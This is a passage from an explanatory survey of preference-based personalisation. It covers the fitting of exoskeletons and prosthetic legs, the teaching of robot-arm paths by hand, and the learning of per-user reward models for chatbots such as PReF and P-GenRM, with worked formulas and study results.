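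The figures also leave out the time people spend judging the results. Suppose a therapist watches five candidate policies in ten situations each, for a minute at a time. This takes 50 minutes for one fixed reward and more than 33 hours for forty personal rewards, and the therapist has to repeat some of it whenever the system revises a formula. Easily generated code makes this imbalance worse because it produces more candidates for people to check. Automatic tests for excessive force or spilled coffee can reject many of them and work for every resident, but only the resident can judge whether an arm feels too close.

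Language models therefore weaken the argument that personal rewards are too laborious to write, but each resident still has to spend time on them. The models can make that time more productive when a resident can explain what is wrong. A complaint such as "I'm afraid it will spill" identifies a missing term that might take many pairwise comparisons to discover. A resident who can only say that the movement feels wrong gives the language model little information and will probably have to try several versions.

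## Fitting a device to one person: parameters, trials and user studies

To judge a setting on an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps people walk or lift, the user has to put the device on and move in it. The same is true of a powered artificial leg. A robot arm's movement can be judged on video, so a resident who can only say that it feels wrong can watch another version.

### Why trials on people are costly

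Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, list session length, fatigue, adaptation and safety among the limits on how much data one user can provide. In their study, six adults walked on a treadmill with motors at their ankles, and each judged 101 settings at each of three speeds, or 303 in total. The device had only two adjustable parameters, the strength and timing of its push.

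Fatigue can also change users' answers. In a second experiment, six adults lifted weights with help from a motor at the elbow, sometimes after unassisted lifts meant to tire them. After 30 unassisted lifts, they tended to prefer stronger help that started earlier. A long fitting session might therefore end with a setting that suits a tired user. The tiring sessions always came last, though, so practice with the device could explain some of the change.

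The order of settings within a session also matters, because a push may feel mild after a stronger one and harsh after a weaker one. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026), a survey, points out that it is hard to apply two settings to a wearer in the same state. A robot arm can return to its starting position before each movement, but an exoskeleton wearer starts the second trial with a different stride and more tired legs.

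Researchers reduce these effects with random trial orders and rest breaks, which make sessions longer. Someone also has to fit the device and supervise. As a result, the exoskeleton studies below each had three to eight participants, all able-bodied. Patients who need such devices may tire sooner and want different things from them.

### Choosing the next walk

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, tried to find a comfortable walk in as few trials as possible. They used Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that moves the wearer's legs. Their program, CoSpar, repeats four steps:

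1. The program picks a setting, such as a step length, and the user walks with it for as long as they need to judge it.
2. The user says whether this walk was better or worse than the previous one, or that they have no preference.
3. The user can also ask for a longer or shorter step. The program then counts the suggested length as preferred to the one just tried.
4. The program updates its estimate of how much the user likes each setting.

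Comparing each walk with the one before saves trials. Twenty walks give up to 19 comparisons this way, but only ten if they are split into separate pairs. The researchers didn't ask about walks further back because users had difficulty remembering more than two.

The estimate in step 4 is a *Gaussian process*. It assigns each setting a *utility*, a number for how much the user likes it. A weighted sum would keep rising or falling as steps got longer, but most people probably have a favourite length somewhere in the middle. A Gaussian process allows any smooth curve. Its main assumption is that similar settings have similar utilities, which a common version expresses as a correlation:

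k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here x and x′ are two settings, and the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the similarity fades. If ℓ is 3 cm, the correlation is 0.95 for step lengths 1 cm apart and 0.14 for step lengths 6 cm apart.

Suppose a user's first answer is that 14 cm steps are better than 10 cm steps. The estimated utility of any step length x is then proportional to k(x, 14) − k(x, 10):

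| Step length (cm) | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated utility | −0.67 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The estimate peaks a little beyond 14 cm, because the answer suggests that longer steps are better. It then falls back towards zero, since one answer about 14 cm provides little evidence about 18 cm. The Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty range around each estimate.

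CoSpar chooses the next walk by drawing a random curve from those that fit the answers so far and picking the setting where that curve is highest. At first the curves differ widely, so the user tries a variety of settings. After more answers, most curves peak in nearly the same place, so the user spends more of the session on walks they like.

Three people each took 20 walks, with 15 possible step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. After five walks, the program had narrowed the search to a fairly small range. At the end, each person tried the lengths with the highest, average and lowest estimated utility, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them in the same order as the program. Three random rankings would all match the program's about once in 216 attempts, so this was probably not luck. The test was easy, though, because the three lengths were chosen to be far apart in utility.

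### LineCoSpar: one line at a time

CoSpar keeps an estimate for every possible setting, so six parameters with ten values each require a million estimates. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, found CoSpar inconveniently slow with four parameters and unworkable with five or more. Their solution, LineCoSpar, considers only a small subset of the settings before each walk.

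The program draws a line in a random direction through the setting with the highest estimated utility so far. Moving along the line changes several parameters together, for example making the steps longer, slower and slightly narrower. The program considers only evenly spaced points on this line and the settings the user has already tried or suggested. It chooses one of them in the same way as CoSpar, and the user walks and compares. Then it draws a new line through the latest best setting. With ten points on each line, the program considers at most 10 + 2 × 29 = 68 settings for the thirtieth walk, instead of a million.

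This removes a computing problem, but the user still has to walk to test the settings. In simulations with six parameters, the program began choosing good settings after about 20 trials if the simulated user also suggested improvements. It took longer with comparisons alone.

The researchers then tested LineCoSpar on six people who had never worn an exoskeleton. It adjusted the length, duration, width and height of their steps and two angles of the pelvis. After an hour of explanation and fitting, each person took 30 walks in about an hour. The researchers then compared each person's best setting with four random ones, without telling the participants they were doing so.

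The best setting won 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four people preferred it every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. After a two-hour fitting, that last person preferred a random setting in the other three comparisons. Four comparisons are too few to tell whether the method failed or the person's answers varied.

The chosen step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 cm, almost the whole range available. This suggests one fixed length would suit some people badly. However, each person did the search only once, so some of the spread may come from the search itself.

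### Two hip exoskeletons

Later studies used lighter devices that add a push at the hips while the wearer supplies most of the effort. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, 2025) and Liu, Li and colleagues (*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, 2026) each tuned six parameters for the strength and timing of this push.

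| | Ramella and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 5 |
| Comparisons per fitting | 12 | 20 |
| Time per fitting | About 9 minutes, without pauses for answers | About 21 minutes, including the final test |
| Final test | Chosen setting against altered versions of it | Chosen setting against random ones |
| Result | Mostly consistent, but four people failed when the rise time changed | Users preferred the chosen setting 90.7% of the time |

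Liu and colleagues used a Gaussian process with a different rule for picking trials. The rule scores each setting by adding a multiple of its uncertainty to its estimated utility. One setting in each pair is chosen with a large multiple, which favours unfamiliar settings, and the other with a small multiple, which favours settings the user probably likes. The five participants already knew the device, so a new user might need longer.

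The 90.7% is hard to interpret because random settings can be easy to beat. Participants chose the optimised setting less often when the random one resembled it. The altered versions in the other study were a harder test. The four failures in that study involved the rise time, or how long the push takes to build up. Ramella and colleagues think people are less sensitive to this once the peak has the right timing and strength. If so, engineers could use the same rise time for everyone, and users would need fewer trials.

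The 2025 study used a weighted sum of the six parameters, which cannot represent a favourite value in the middle of a range. All eight people ended up with a hip-extending push that peaked close to the earliest time the program allowed, and they may have wanted it even earlier.

Engineers set such limits in both studies. The 2025 device, for example, kept its peak push between 5 and 8 newton-metres so that no setting would be uncomfortable. The search for a personal setting stayed within a range that engineers had chosen in advance and used for every participant.

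### Different settings for different activities

One good setting may not be enough. In the ankle study, people who walked faster preferred a stronger push that peaked earlier in the stride. The best setting can also depend on whether someone is carrying a load. In *Interactions Between Transfemoral Amputees and a Powered Knee Prosthesis During Load Carriage*, an expert tuned powered knees for people with above-knee amputations, once with a load and once without. The settings for carrying a load were about 9% stiffer on average.

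Baek and colleagues reduced the number of extra trials by treating walking speed as another input to the Gaussian process, so an answer at one speed also shifts the estimates at nearby speeds. With five trials at each speed, the estimated utilities had a correlation of 0.72 with a reference based on all 101 trials. Fitting each speed separately gave a correlation of 0.64 and would have needed about eight trials to reach 0.72.

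For the elbow device, sharing saved only one trial in six, and it made the estimates slightly worse when there were 16 or more trials per condition. In simulations, sharing also did harm when a user's preferences in different conditions had little in common.

The researchers calculated all these savings by reanalysing recorded answers, so the savings still need testing in live fittings. The recorded answers were also more consistent than ordinary ones, because the researchers had users repeat any comparison that contradicted their own ratings until the two agreed.

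### How long a specialist takes

A specialist can tune a device by hand, but this takes the patient's time as well as the specialist's. *Gait quality in prosthesis users is reflected by force-based metrics* describes tuning a powered foot as subjective trial and error that can exhaust and frustrate the user.

In *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control*, Reznick, Best and Gregg (2025) measured how long it took to tune a powered prosthetic knee and ankle. They cite earlier work in which a leg with 140 parameters took about five hours to tune. The prosthetist in their study took about 20 minutes, with eight rounds of adjustment for walking and five for sitting and standing.

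Most of the reduction in tuning effort came from work the engineers had done in advance. They started with a controller modelled on how able-bodied people move, and gave the prosthetist five settings with familiar meanings, such as the strength of the ankle's push. The software converted each setting into changes in many underlying parameters. It also applied the adjustments for level ground to slopes, so the patient didn't have to repeat the process there.

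The session was a case study of one man, who was familiar with both the prosthetist and the untuned leg. Reznick and colleagues compare it to an eye test because he repeatedly chose between two options. Hand tuning can thus use the same kind of answers as CoSpar, but a specialist rather than a program decides what to try next.

In a blind test afterwards, the man preferred the tuned setting for standing up but the untuned one for walking. The researchers think he was used to the old setting and hadn't had time to adapt. The prosthetist would normally have sent him home for a few weeks and then refined the settings, so the 20 minutes covers only a first fitting.

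Software can also tune a prosthetic leg without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Human-prosthesis cooperation*, a reinforcement learning program adjusted 12 parameters of a powered knee every four strides until the knee followed a normal walking pattern. The reward was fixed, since the target pattern was the same for everyone, but the resulting parameters could differ from person to person. This method saves the specialist's time, but the patient still has to walk, in bouts of about two minutes to prevent fatigue.

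None of these studies compared a specialist's settings with preference-learned ones on the same people. The prosthetist's settings were tested against the untuned leg, and the learned hip settings against random ones.

### When comfort and measurements disagree

Using a measurement such as energy use instead of asking people about comfort would avoid inconsistent answers, but it wouldn't necessarily save time. Liu and colleagues had people walk for five minutes in each condition to measure energy use from their breathing, whereas comparisons in the 2025 hip study took only 20 seconds with each setting.

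In the first CoSpar study, energy use gave no useful information about preference. Atalante moves the wearer's legs, so a walk can be more comfortable without taking less effort.

Stability didn't predict comfort reliably either. In the LineCoSpar study, Tucker and colleagues tested two formulas. The static formula favoured keeping the body's weight over the supporting foot. The dynamic formula favoured a walk in which the body moves ahead of that foot and the next step catches it. The dynamic formula predicted all of one participant's choices but only 12.5% of another's, while the static formula predicted all of the second participant's choices. They concluded that probably no single measure captures what every user wants. They had only a few comparisons per person, but a fixed reward based on either formula would have suited one of these two people badly.

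The case study of the artificial leg shows the same conflict within one person. The tuned setting made the man's walk more symmetrical, but he preferred the untuned one.

With the lighter hip devices, comfort and measurements agreed better. People in the 2025 study chose settings that wasted less of the motor's power working against their own movement. In the 2026 study, the preferred settings reduced energy use by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with wearing the device switched off. The saving was smaller compared with not wearing it, at 8.6% to 13.0%, because the wearer has to carry its 3.8 kg. At most three people took part in these measurements. The researchers didn't measure energy use with a good shared setting, so it's unclear how much of the saving came from personalisation.

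Comfort may also be the wrong goal for someone in rehabilitation, who might benefit from a setting that makes the muscles work harder. Liu and colleagues suggest combining patients' answers with clinicians' judgements. Someone would then have to decide which should count for more when the two conflict.

### Correcting a robot arm by hand

A robot arm can be taught more quickly, because the user can take hold of it and show it a better path. Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues tested this in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (2023) with 14 people, eight of whom had no experience with robot arms. The arm had to carry tomatoes around an obstacle. Its reward included features for height above the table, distance from the obstacle, which side to pass on, and speed.

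After each demonstration, the program updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the person's path − features of the robot's path)

The learning rate α sets the size of the change. With b = 0.1 in the cup formula, the arm follows path A, 10 cm from the resident's face. The resident pushes it out to 25 cm. If α is 0.01 and the weight on seconds stays fixed, b rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15, to 0.25. This is above the tipping point of 0.2, so one correction makes the arm choose path B. A single comparison would only have shown which path the resident preferred.

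Participants chose their own preferences and taught them by guiding the arm. After about ten minutes of practice, they spent an average of 16.5 seconds guiding it before they were satisfied. Most needed only the first demonstration, even when the researchers moved the start, the goal or the obstacle. One person with strict views about height gave three rounds of feedback on the first task.

In a second experiment, the researchers specified three preferences, such as staying far from the obstacle, and participants demonstrated how they understood them. The learned paths differed from the demonstrations by 14% to 20% of the distance from start to goal. Paths generated with one preference deliberately left out differed by 23% to 39%, and participants rated them lower.

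The speed of teaching depended on features the researchers chose and weights they set by hand for short paths and avoiding collisions. A strong preference for staying close to the obstacle could still produce a path that briefly hit it, and raising the collision penalty interfered with other preferences.

Guiding an arm can also be difficult for people who lack strength or dexterity, as Tarakli and Di Nuovo (2025) note in *Personalised Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Task Pre-training*. A resident who can't lift a cup may well be unable to push a robot arm. A carer could guide the arm instead, but the reward would then reflect the carer's idea of a comfortable distance.

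### Choosing a setting or training a policy

CoSpar estimates how much a user likes each setting of a controller that engineers have already built, then picks the setting with the highest estimate. Ramella and colleagues call their fitted formula a reward function, but it also scores settings, and they do not train a policy on it. The robot arm's reward does more, because a planner can use it to find a path in a scene the user has never shown the robot. A reward used to train a policy has to guide everything the machine does, including in situations that no user has judged.

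Training a policy directly on a user's feedback demands far more of that user. Tarakli and Di Nuovo point out that a robot acts at random at first, so the user has to correct it constantly. To shorten this stage, they first trained a simulated fruit-picking robot on related tasks with written rewards, then taught it one user's preferred mix of strawberries, apples and blueberries. The earlier training cut the steps needed for the new task by a factor of eight. But training runs lasted up to a million steps, so even an eighth could mean more than 100,000 actions to judge. The feedback was simulated, so user fatigue didn't affect the results.

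Twenty or thirty walks can be enough to choose a step length because the exoskeleton can already walk. If it also had to learn to walk from the user's answers, the early trials would include falls. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* reports that few exoskeleton studies have used preferences to train complex policies, and this risk helps explain why.

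## How many answers a personal reward needs

A chatbot's reward model has to learn much more about its user than a favourite step length. If it starts from nothing, it must learn how replies can differ as well as which differences the user likes. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on the answers of single simulated users. Each model needed more than 500 pairwise comparisons to reach its full accuracy. At 30 seconds per comparison, that would take a real user over four hours.

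Most of this learning isn't personal, so a model with a shared part, like the one Park and colleagues proposed, can do it using other people's answers. Suppose a language model represents each reply as 1,000 numbers. A separate weighted sum for each of 500 users has 500,000 weights to fit. If the users share a layer that condenses the 1,000 numbers into eight features, there are only 12,000 weights to fit, 8,000 in the layer and 4,000 in the 500 user vectors.

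Park and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the shortfall in a user's reward has a shared part and a personal part. The shared part shrinks as everyone's answers accumulate, but the personal part shrinks only with the user's own answers, roughly as √(k/n), where k is the length of the user vector and n is the number of those answers. Halving the personal part takes four times as many answers, and a vector twice as long needs twice as many answers for the same accuracy. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case, so a short user vector is the main way to reduce the number of answers each user must give.

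### Reward factorisation

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method *PReF*, for personalisation via reward factorisation. It gives each reply the reward

reward = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λ_Jφ_J

The φs are *base rewards*. A neural network computes them from the user's message and the reply, and they are the same for everyone. The λs are the user vector.

The program learns the base rewards from users' preferences, without anyone specifying what each reward should measure. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first reply and 0 if they preferred the second. *Singular value decomposition* finds a small number of patterns whose weighted sums come closest to reproducing the table. Starting from these patterns, the program adjusts the network and all the user vectors together to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss.

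The starting point matters because the program fits both factors of a product at once and can easily reach a poor solution. When the researchers started from random values instead, the results varied much more between runs. The scale is also arbitrary, since doubling every base reward and halving every user vector leaves the predictions unchanged. A penalty on large user vectors fixes the scale.

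For a new user, the program keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only the weights. This is *logistic regression*, the same calculation we used to find b from two answers about the cup, but with several weights instead of one. It has a single best fit, so the program can't get stuck on a poor one.

The designer still has to choose the number of base rewards. More of them can describe finer differences between people but also lengthen the user vector. In a test with 40 answers per user, the benefit of adding base rewards levelled off at about six.

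The table is harder to get than the new user's answers, because several people have to judge the same pairs. The PRISM dataset, which records how 1,500 people around the world rated chatbot replies, doesn't have this overlap, so the researchers had a language model simulate the participants' judgements from their descriptions of themselves. It produced 50 judgements for each pair, or about 110,000 in total, which filled only about 3% of the table.

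### Choosing the next question

A user who has already answered three questions about length has little to add by answering a fourth. PReF therefore looks for the pair of replies on which its prediction could be furthest out, given what it still doesn't know about the user's weights. It keeps a running matrix H of what the answers have covered:

H = βI + sum of p(1 − p) d dᵀ over the questions asked so far

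uncertainty of a new pair = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

Here d is the vector of differences between two replies in each base reward, p is the predicted chance that the user prefers the first reply, β is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix.

With two base rewards, length and formality, and β = 1, H starts with an entry of 1 for each. The first question compares replies that differ by 2 in length and not at all in formality. Nothing is known yet about which reply the user will prefer, so p = 0.5, and the answer adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the entry for length. That entry is now 2, and the entry for formality is still 1. A new pair that differs by 1 in length alone has an uncertainty of √(1/2), or about 0.71. A pair that differs by 1 in formality alone has an uncertainty of 1, so the program selects a question about formality next.

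This differs from asking whatever looks like an even bet. Someone who doesn't care about length will answer questions about it unpredictably, and after a few answers the program can be fairly sure that the weight on length is near zero. More questions about length would still be even bets, but they would add little. Easy questions also add little, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at even odds to about 0.05 when the program is 95% sure of the answer.

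In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that each user needs to answer 10 to 20 questions, which takes five to ten minutes at 30 seconds per question.

### Fifteen answers from real people

To test PReF on people, the researchers first learned the base rewards from 84 simulated users. Each simulated user had two traits, such as liking concise replies and liking humorous ones, from a list covering seven qualities. The researchers then recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in scientific and technical fields at Harvard and MIT, and reported individual results for 25.

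Each volunteer saw 30 pairs of replies and chose the better reply or neither. PReF picked the first 15 pairs and used the answers to fit the volunteer's weights. In each of the other 15, one reply was the default from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was a personalised version of it. The volunteers didn't know the task had two parts.

The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they had it rewrite its default reply many times, each with a random combination of traits, and showed the volunteer the rewrite with the highest personal reward. This personalised reply won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

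Volunteers varied widely around this average. Some chose the personalised reply almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven qualities may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about. If so, more answers from them wouldn't have helped.

Fifteen answers were evidently enough for a personal reward to pick a reply that beat the default. It is less clear how much of that success came from personalisation, because the study did not compare the personal reward with a good fixed one. If most of these volunteers liked concise replies, a single shared reward could have picked a concise rewrite from the same pool and beaten the default too.

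Users can also state what they want. Each PRISM participant had written instructions for a chatbot. Replies that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised replies 62% of the time. Replies chosen by PReF beat unpersonalised replies 77% of the time after five answers and 80% after ten. However, a language model simulated the participants in this test, and people might judge the replies differently.

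### How much ten answers can reveal

Each yes-or-no answer can at most double the number of groups into which a method divides users. Ten answers therefore distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of user. Choosing the questions well brings a method closer to this limit but can't raise it.

Even with this limit, 17 answers could in principle distinguish all 78,125 combinations that someone tuning eight weights by hand faces, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. This would require every question to split the remaining combinations in half.

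Real answers are less reliable. In the cup example, a resident with b = 0.3 chose path A 18% of the time, despite preferring path B. A perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer carries one *bit* of information. An answer with an 18% chance of being wrong carries only

1 + 0.82 log₂ 0.82 + 0.18 log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.32 bits

Ten such answers carry about 3.2 bits, enough to separate roughly nine kinds of user reliably.

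A personal reward can be useful after only ten answers because it only has to identify the user approximately. Users with similar vectors often prefer the same reply, and most users probably resemble someone in the shared data. Ten answers serve people with unusual tastes less well, because it takes more evidence to justify treating a user's tastes as rare.

### Features learned from identified raters

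Other methods also combine shared data with a few answers from the new user, but differ in how they turn those answers into a reward.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula as PReF. A shared network computes the features, and logistic regression finds a new user's weights. The training data has to record which rater gave each answer, but not the rater's name. Designers can also add their own features to the learned ones, for example to measure factual accuracy or safety.

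To control exactly how much users disagreed, the researchers simulated them. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 qualities, such as a reply's length or its number of adverbs. This gives 2¹³ = 8,192 kinds of user, too many for ten answers to tell apart. After ten answers, the model predicted about 70% of a new user's choices. It adapted well with 30, and further answers improved it only slightly. The simulated users never made careless choices, so real people might need to give more answers.

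Personalisation depended on knowing who gave each training answer. The researchers also took an ordinary reward model, trained on pooled answers, and refitted its last layer to each new user, but this did no better than leaving the model unchanged. When answers are pooled, opposing preferences cancel out, so the model learns little about qualities that some people like and others dislike. A company that stored its comparisons without recording who made them may therefore have to collect them again before it can offer personal rewards.

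### Reading the answers instead of fitting weights

Poddar and colleagues proposed *variational preference learning* (VPL) in 2024. It replaces the fitting with a neural network called an encoder, which reads the user's past choices and outputs a user vector. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input. The encoder learns from many earlier users. It also outputs a measure of its uncertainty, which the system can use to pick the next question.

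VPL's encoder was trained on many users, so it can make a good guess from only a few answers. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on simulated users, VPL scored 78% after five answers and PReF scored 77%. After ten answers, VPL scored 80% and PReF 83%. After 20, VPL was still at 80%, while PReF had reached 85%. An encoder can be poor at using a long list of answers, whereas PReF's logistic regression becomes more precise with each one.

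### Learning a good starting point

*Meta reward modelling* (MRM) keeps the weighted sum but changes where the fitting starts. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) give every new user the same initial weights, then adjust them in one or a few small steps to better fit the user's answers.

The cup formula shows why the starting point matters. For a resident who chooses path B, one step changes b to

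new b = old b + α × (1 − p) × 15

where α is the size of the step, p is the predicted chance of that choice and 15 is the difference between the paths in centimetres. Let α = 0.01. If b starts at 0.2, then p = 0.5 and b rises to 0.275, so the arm now takes path B. If the resident had chosen path A, b would have fallen to 0.125. One answer is enough in either case. If b starts at 0 instead, p is about 5% and choosing path B raises b only to 0.14, so the arm still takes the path the resident rejected. Fitting b fully to one answer wouldn't work either, because b would then have no finite best value.

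To find its starting weights, MRM adjusts the weights for each user in the training data using a tenth of that user's answers and tests the result on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the base rewards so that the adjusted weights would have done better. This process alone would favour the majority, so MRM counts the users it predicts worst more heavily.

Two base rewards were enough in these experiments, so the user vector is very short. A new user supplied 50 comparisons of summaries in one dataset and answers from about three conversations in the other, PRISM. With so little data, MRM's predictions for new PRISM users were only about one percentage point better than those of a single shared reward. Cai and colleagues assume that a user's preferences stay the same. If those preferences change, the user has to answer again, which is easier with a method that needs few answers.

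### Writing a rubric from three choices

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that comes close to a written reward. The model reads a user's past choices and any stated preferences, writes a short description of the user and then a weighted scoring rubric, and scores new replies against the rubric.

The rubric can change with the subject. When one user asked for music recommendations, the model gave 30 points to helpfulness and 20 to factual accuracy. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it raised accuracy to 25 and added 15 points for willingness to explore several viewpoints. A user could read such a rubric and object to it, which is almost impossible with a list of unlabelled weights.

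Three past choices from a user were enough. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 60% with one choice to 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth made no difference. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish only eight kinds of user, but the model also reads the user's messages, which can reveal a good deal about what they want.

P-GenRM also uses the preferences of similar users. It sorts everyone into 50 groups, finds the new user's nearest neighbours and averages scores based on their preferences with scores based on the user's own. The best combination used 16 rubrics for the user and eight from neighbours, and raised accuracy to 76%. Using eight neighbours alone lowered it to 67%. Similar users' preferences can thus supplement a person's own answers but can't replace them.

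P-GenRM takes longer to score a reply than the weighted sums do, because it has to generate a page of text first, while they need only a quick calculation.

| Method | What it keeps for each user | How it uses a new user's answers | Answers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 6 to 8 weights | Logistic regression on chosen questions | 10–20 |
| Reward features | Usually 32 weights | Logistic regression | 10–30 |
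| VPL | A vector from an encoder | Reads them all at once | 5–10, then little gain |
| MRM | 2 weights | Small steps from a learned start | About 3 conversations, or 50 comparisons |
| P-GenRM | Past choices and a written profile | Writes a rubric | 3 |

The tests used different data and measures of success, so the figures in the last column aren't a ranking. But even the largest is a tenth of the 500 comparisons a separate model needs.

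### Whose answers go into the shared data

These methods shift most of the work from the new user to the people who supply the shared data. A company that can collect 10,000 answers must choose between asking many people a few questions each and asking fewer people more questions.

Barreto and colleagues' analysis favours many people. They bound the gap between how well a model fits its raters and how well it predicts other users. For m raters who give n answers each, the main term of the bound is proportional to

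√((W/n + B)/m)

W measures how much the model's errors vary within one rater's answers, and B measures how much they vary between raters. Extra answers per rater reduce only W/n. If W and B are both 1, the expression is 0.10 with 100 raters giving 100 answers each. With 10,000 raters giving one answer each, it is 0.014, about seven times smaller.

No company should go as far as collecting only one answer from each rater. One answer can't determine a rater's own vector, so a program couldn't learn which qualities go together in one person's taste. PReF also needs several people to judge the same pairs. Still, a few raters who each answer many questions can't replace a broad group.

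Adding more raters doesn't help either if they all care about the same qualities in the same proportion. Suppose this is true of distance and tilt for every resident who supplies data for the cup-carrying arm. Some care a lot and some only a little, but nobody fears spills without also disliking closeness. The program can then learn only a single combined quality from their answers, and can't work out how much of it comes from distance and how much from tilt. That combined quality works for these residents, but not for a new one who fears spills and doesn't mind the arm coming close.

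According to a theorem in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026), a system learns the shared model efficiently only if its users differ in the directions that can change which answer is best. Other differences don't matter. A simple way to meet this condition is to have user vectors that together cover every direction. With eight base rewards, that requires eight users, none of whose vectors is a weighted sum of the others'. The vectors of the residents above don't cover every direction, because they all lie along one line.

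If the condition holds, the total loss from mistakes stays below a fixed limit for a system that always acts on its current best estimate, however long it runs. If the condition doesn't hold, the total loss for every learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions.

The "only if" half of the theorem calls for some caution because Kang also assumes that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by some minimum margin in every plausible version of the model. Two versions that predict nearly the same choices must then agree about the best answers, so it's hard to see how diversity could fail while this assumption holds. The fixed limit may also be large. In Kang's simulation with ten users, the total cost levelled off within 200,000 rounds, which allows for up to 20,000 answers per user.

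It makes sense for the manufacturer of the care-home arm to recruit residents with unusual combinations of wishes, even if they are a small minority, because a hundred more residents with ordinary tastes would add less.

### When the shared data pays for itself

Whether all this saves labour depends on the number of users. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shared dataset takes 1,000 hours of people's time, that each new user then spends 10 minutes answering questions, and that tuning a reward by hand takes two hours per user. For N users, the totals in hours are

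learned: 1,000 + N/6

tuned by hand: 2N

| Users | Learned | Tuned by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,007 | 80 |
| 545 | 1,090.8 | 1,090 |
| 546 | 1,091 | 1,092 |
| 5,000 | 1,833 | 10,000 |

Learning takes less time than tuning by hand once there are at least 546 users. A care home with forty residents should tune by hand, but a manufacturer that supplies 14 such homes has 560 residents and would save time by learning.

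The figures are at least plausible. At 30 seconds an answer, people would need about 920 hours to give the 110,000 answers that a language model simulated for PReF. Answering 20 questions would take ten minutes.

The result depends heavily on how long hand tuning takes. The prosthetist who fitted a powered leg needed about 20 minutes for a first session. At that speed, each user saves only ten minutes by answering questions instead, and the learned reward doesn't save time overall until there are more than 6,000 users. If a language model can turn a resident's comments into a good reward in ten minutes, collecting the shared data never saves time overall.

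Several factors could raise or lower the figure. The 1,000 hours might have to be repeated when the manufacturer adds a sensor or sells the arm for a new task, and a simulated dataset might replace many of them. An hour of hand tuning also isn't equivalent to an hour of rating, because tuning takes a specialist's time as well as the resident's, while raters for the shared data need no special training. For an exoskeleton, giving 20 answers takes about 20 walks, which is much more tiring than reading 20 pairs of replies.

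## Whether personal rewards match what people prefer

Even a personal reward that is easy to write, tune and learn is worth little if a good shared reward would suit people almost as well. The possible gain depends on how often users disagree with each other and how consistent each user's own preferences are.

### How much there is to gain

Suppose 80% of residents have b = 0.3 and 20% have b = 0.1, and the manufacturer wants to predict whether each resident will choose path A or path B. The best shared reward predicts path B for everyone. It gets 82% of the majority's choices right and 18% of the minority's, or 69% overall. A perfect personal reward gets 82% right in both groups, which is the maximum possible because residents choose the path they like less 18% of the time. Personalisation can therefore raise overall accuracy by at most 13 percentage points, although it can raise accuracy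 for the minority by 64. If the two groups were the same size, it could raise overall accuracy by 32 points.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe the room for personalisation as the gap between the accuracy of a pooled reward model, its lower limit, and the consistency of each person's answers, its upper limit. They think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. It may be lower when two options are nearly alike or people have no strong view.

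*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) treats translations, reformatting and questions with one correct answer as impossible to personalise.

Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets. They counted a pair of replies as disputed if any user disagreed with the others, and as strongly disputed if at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority.

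| Dataset | Whose choices? | Disputed | Strongly disputed | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models playing users | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | Five people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Only TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, contains real people's choices. P-SOUPS deliberately gives its users opposing tastes, so its 100% figure doesn't measure how often people disagree.

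### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, from a general reward model with no further training to a separate model for each user. The table shows how many choices five of these methods predicted correctly with the most training data.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| A separate model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
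| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Shared model with user vectors | 86% | 88% | 68% |

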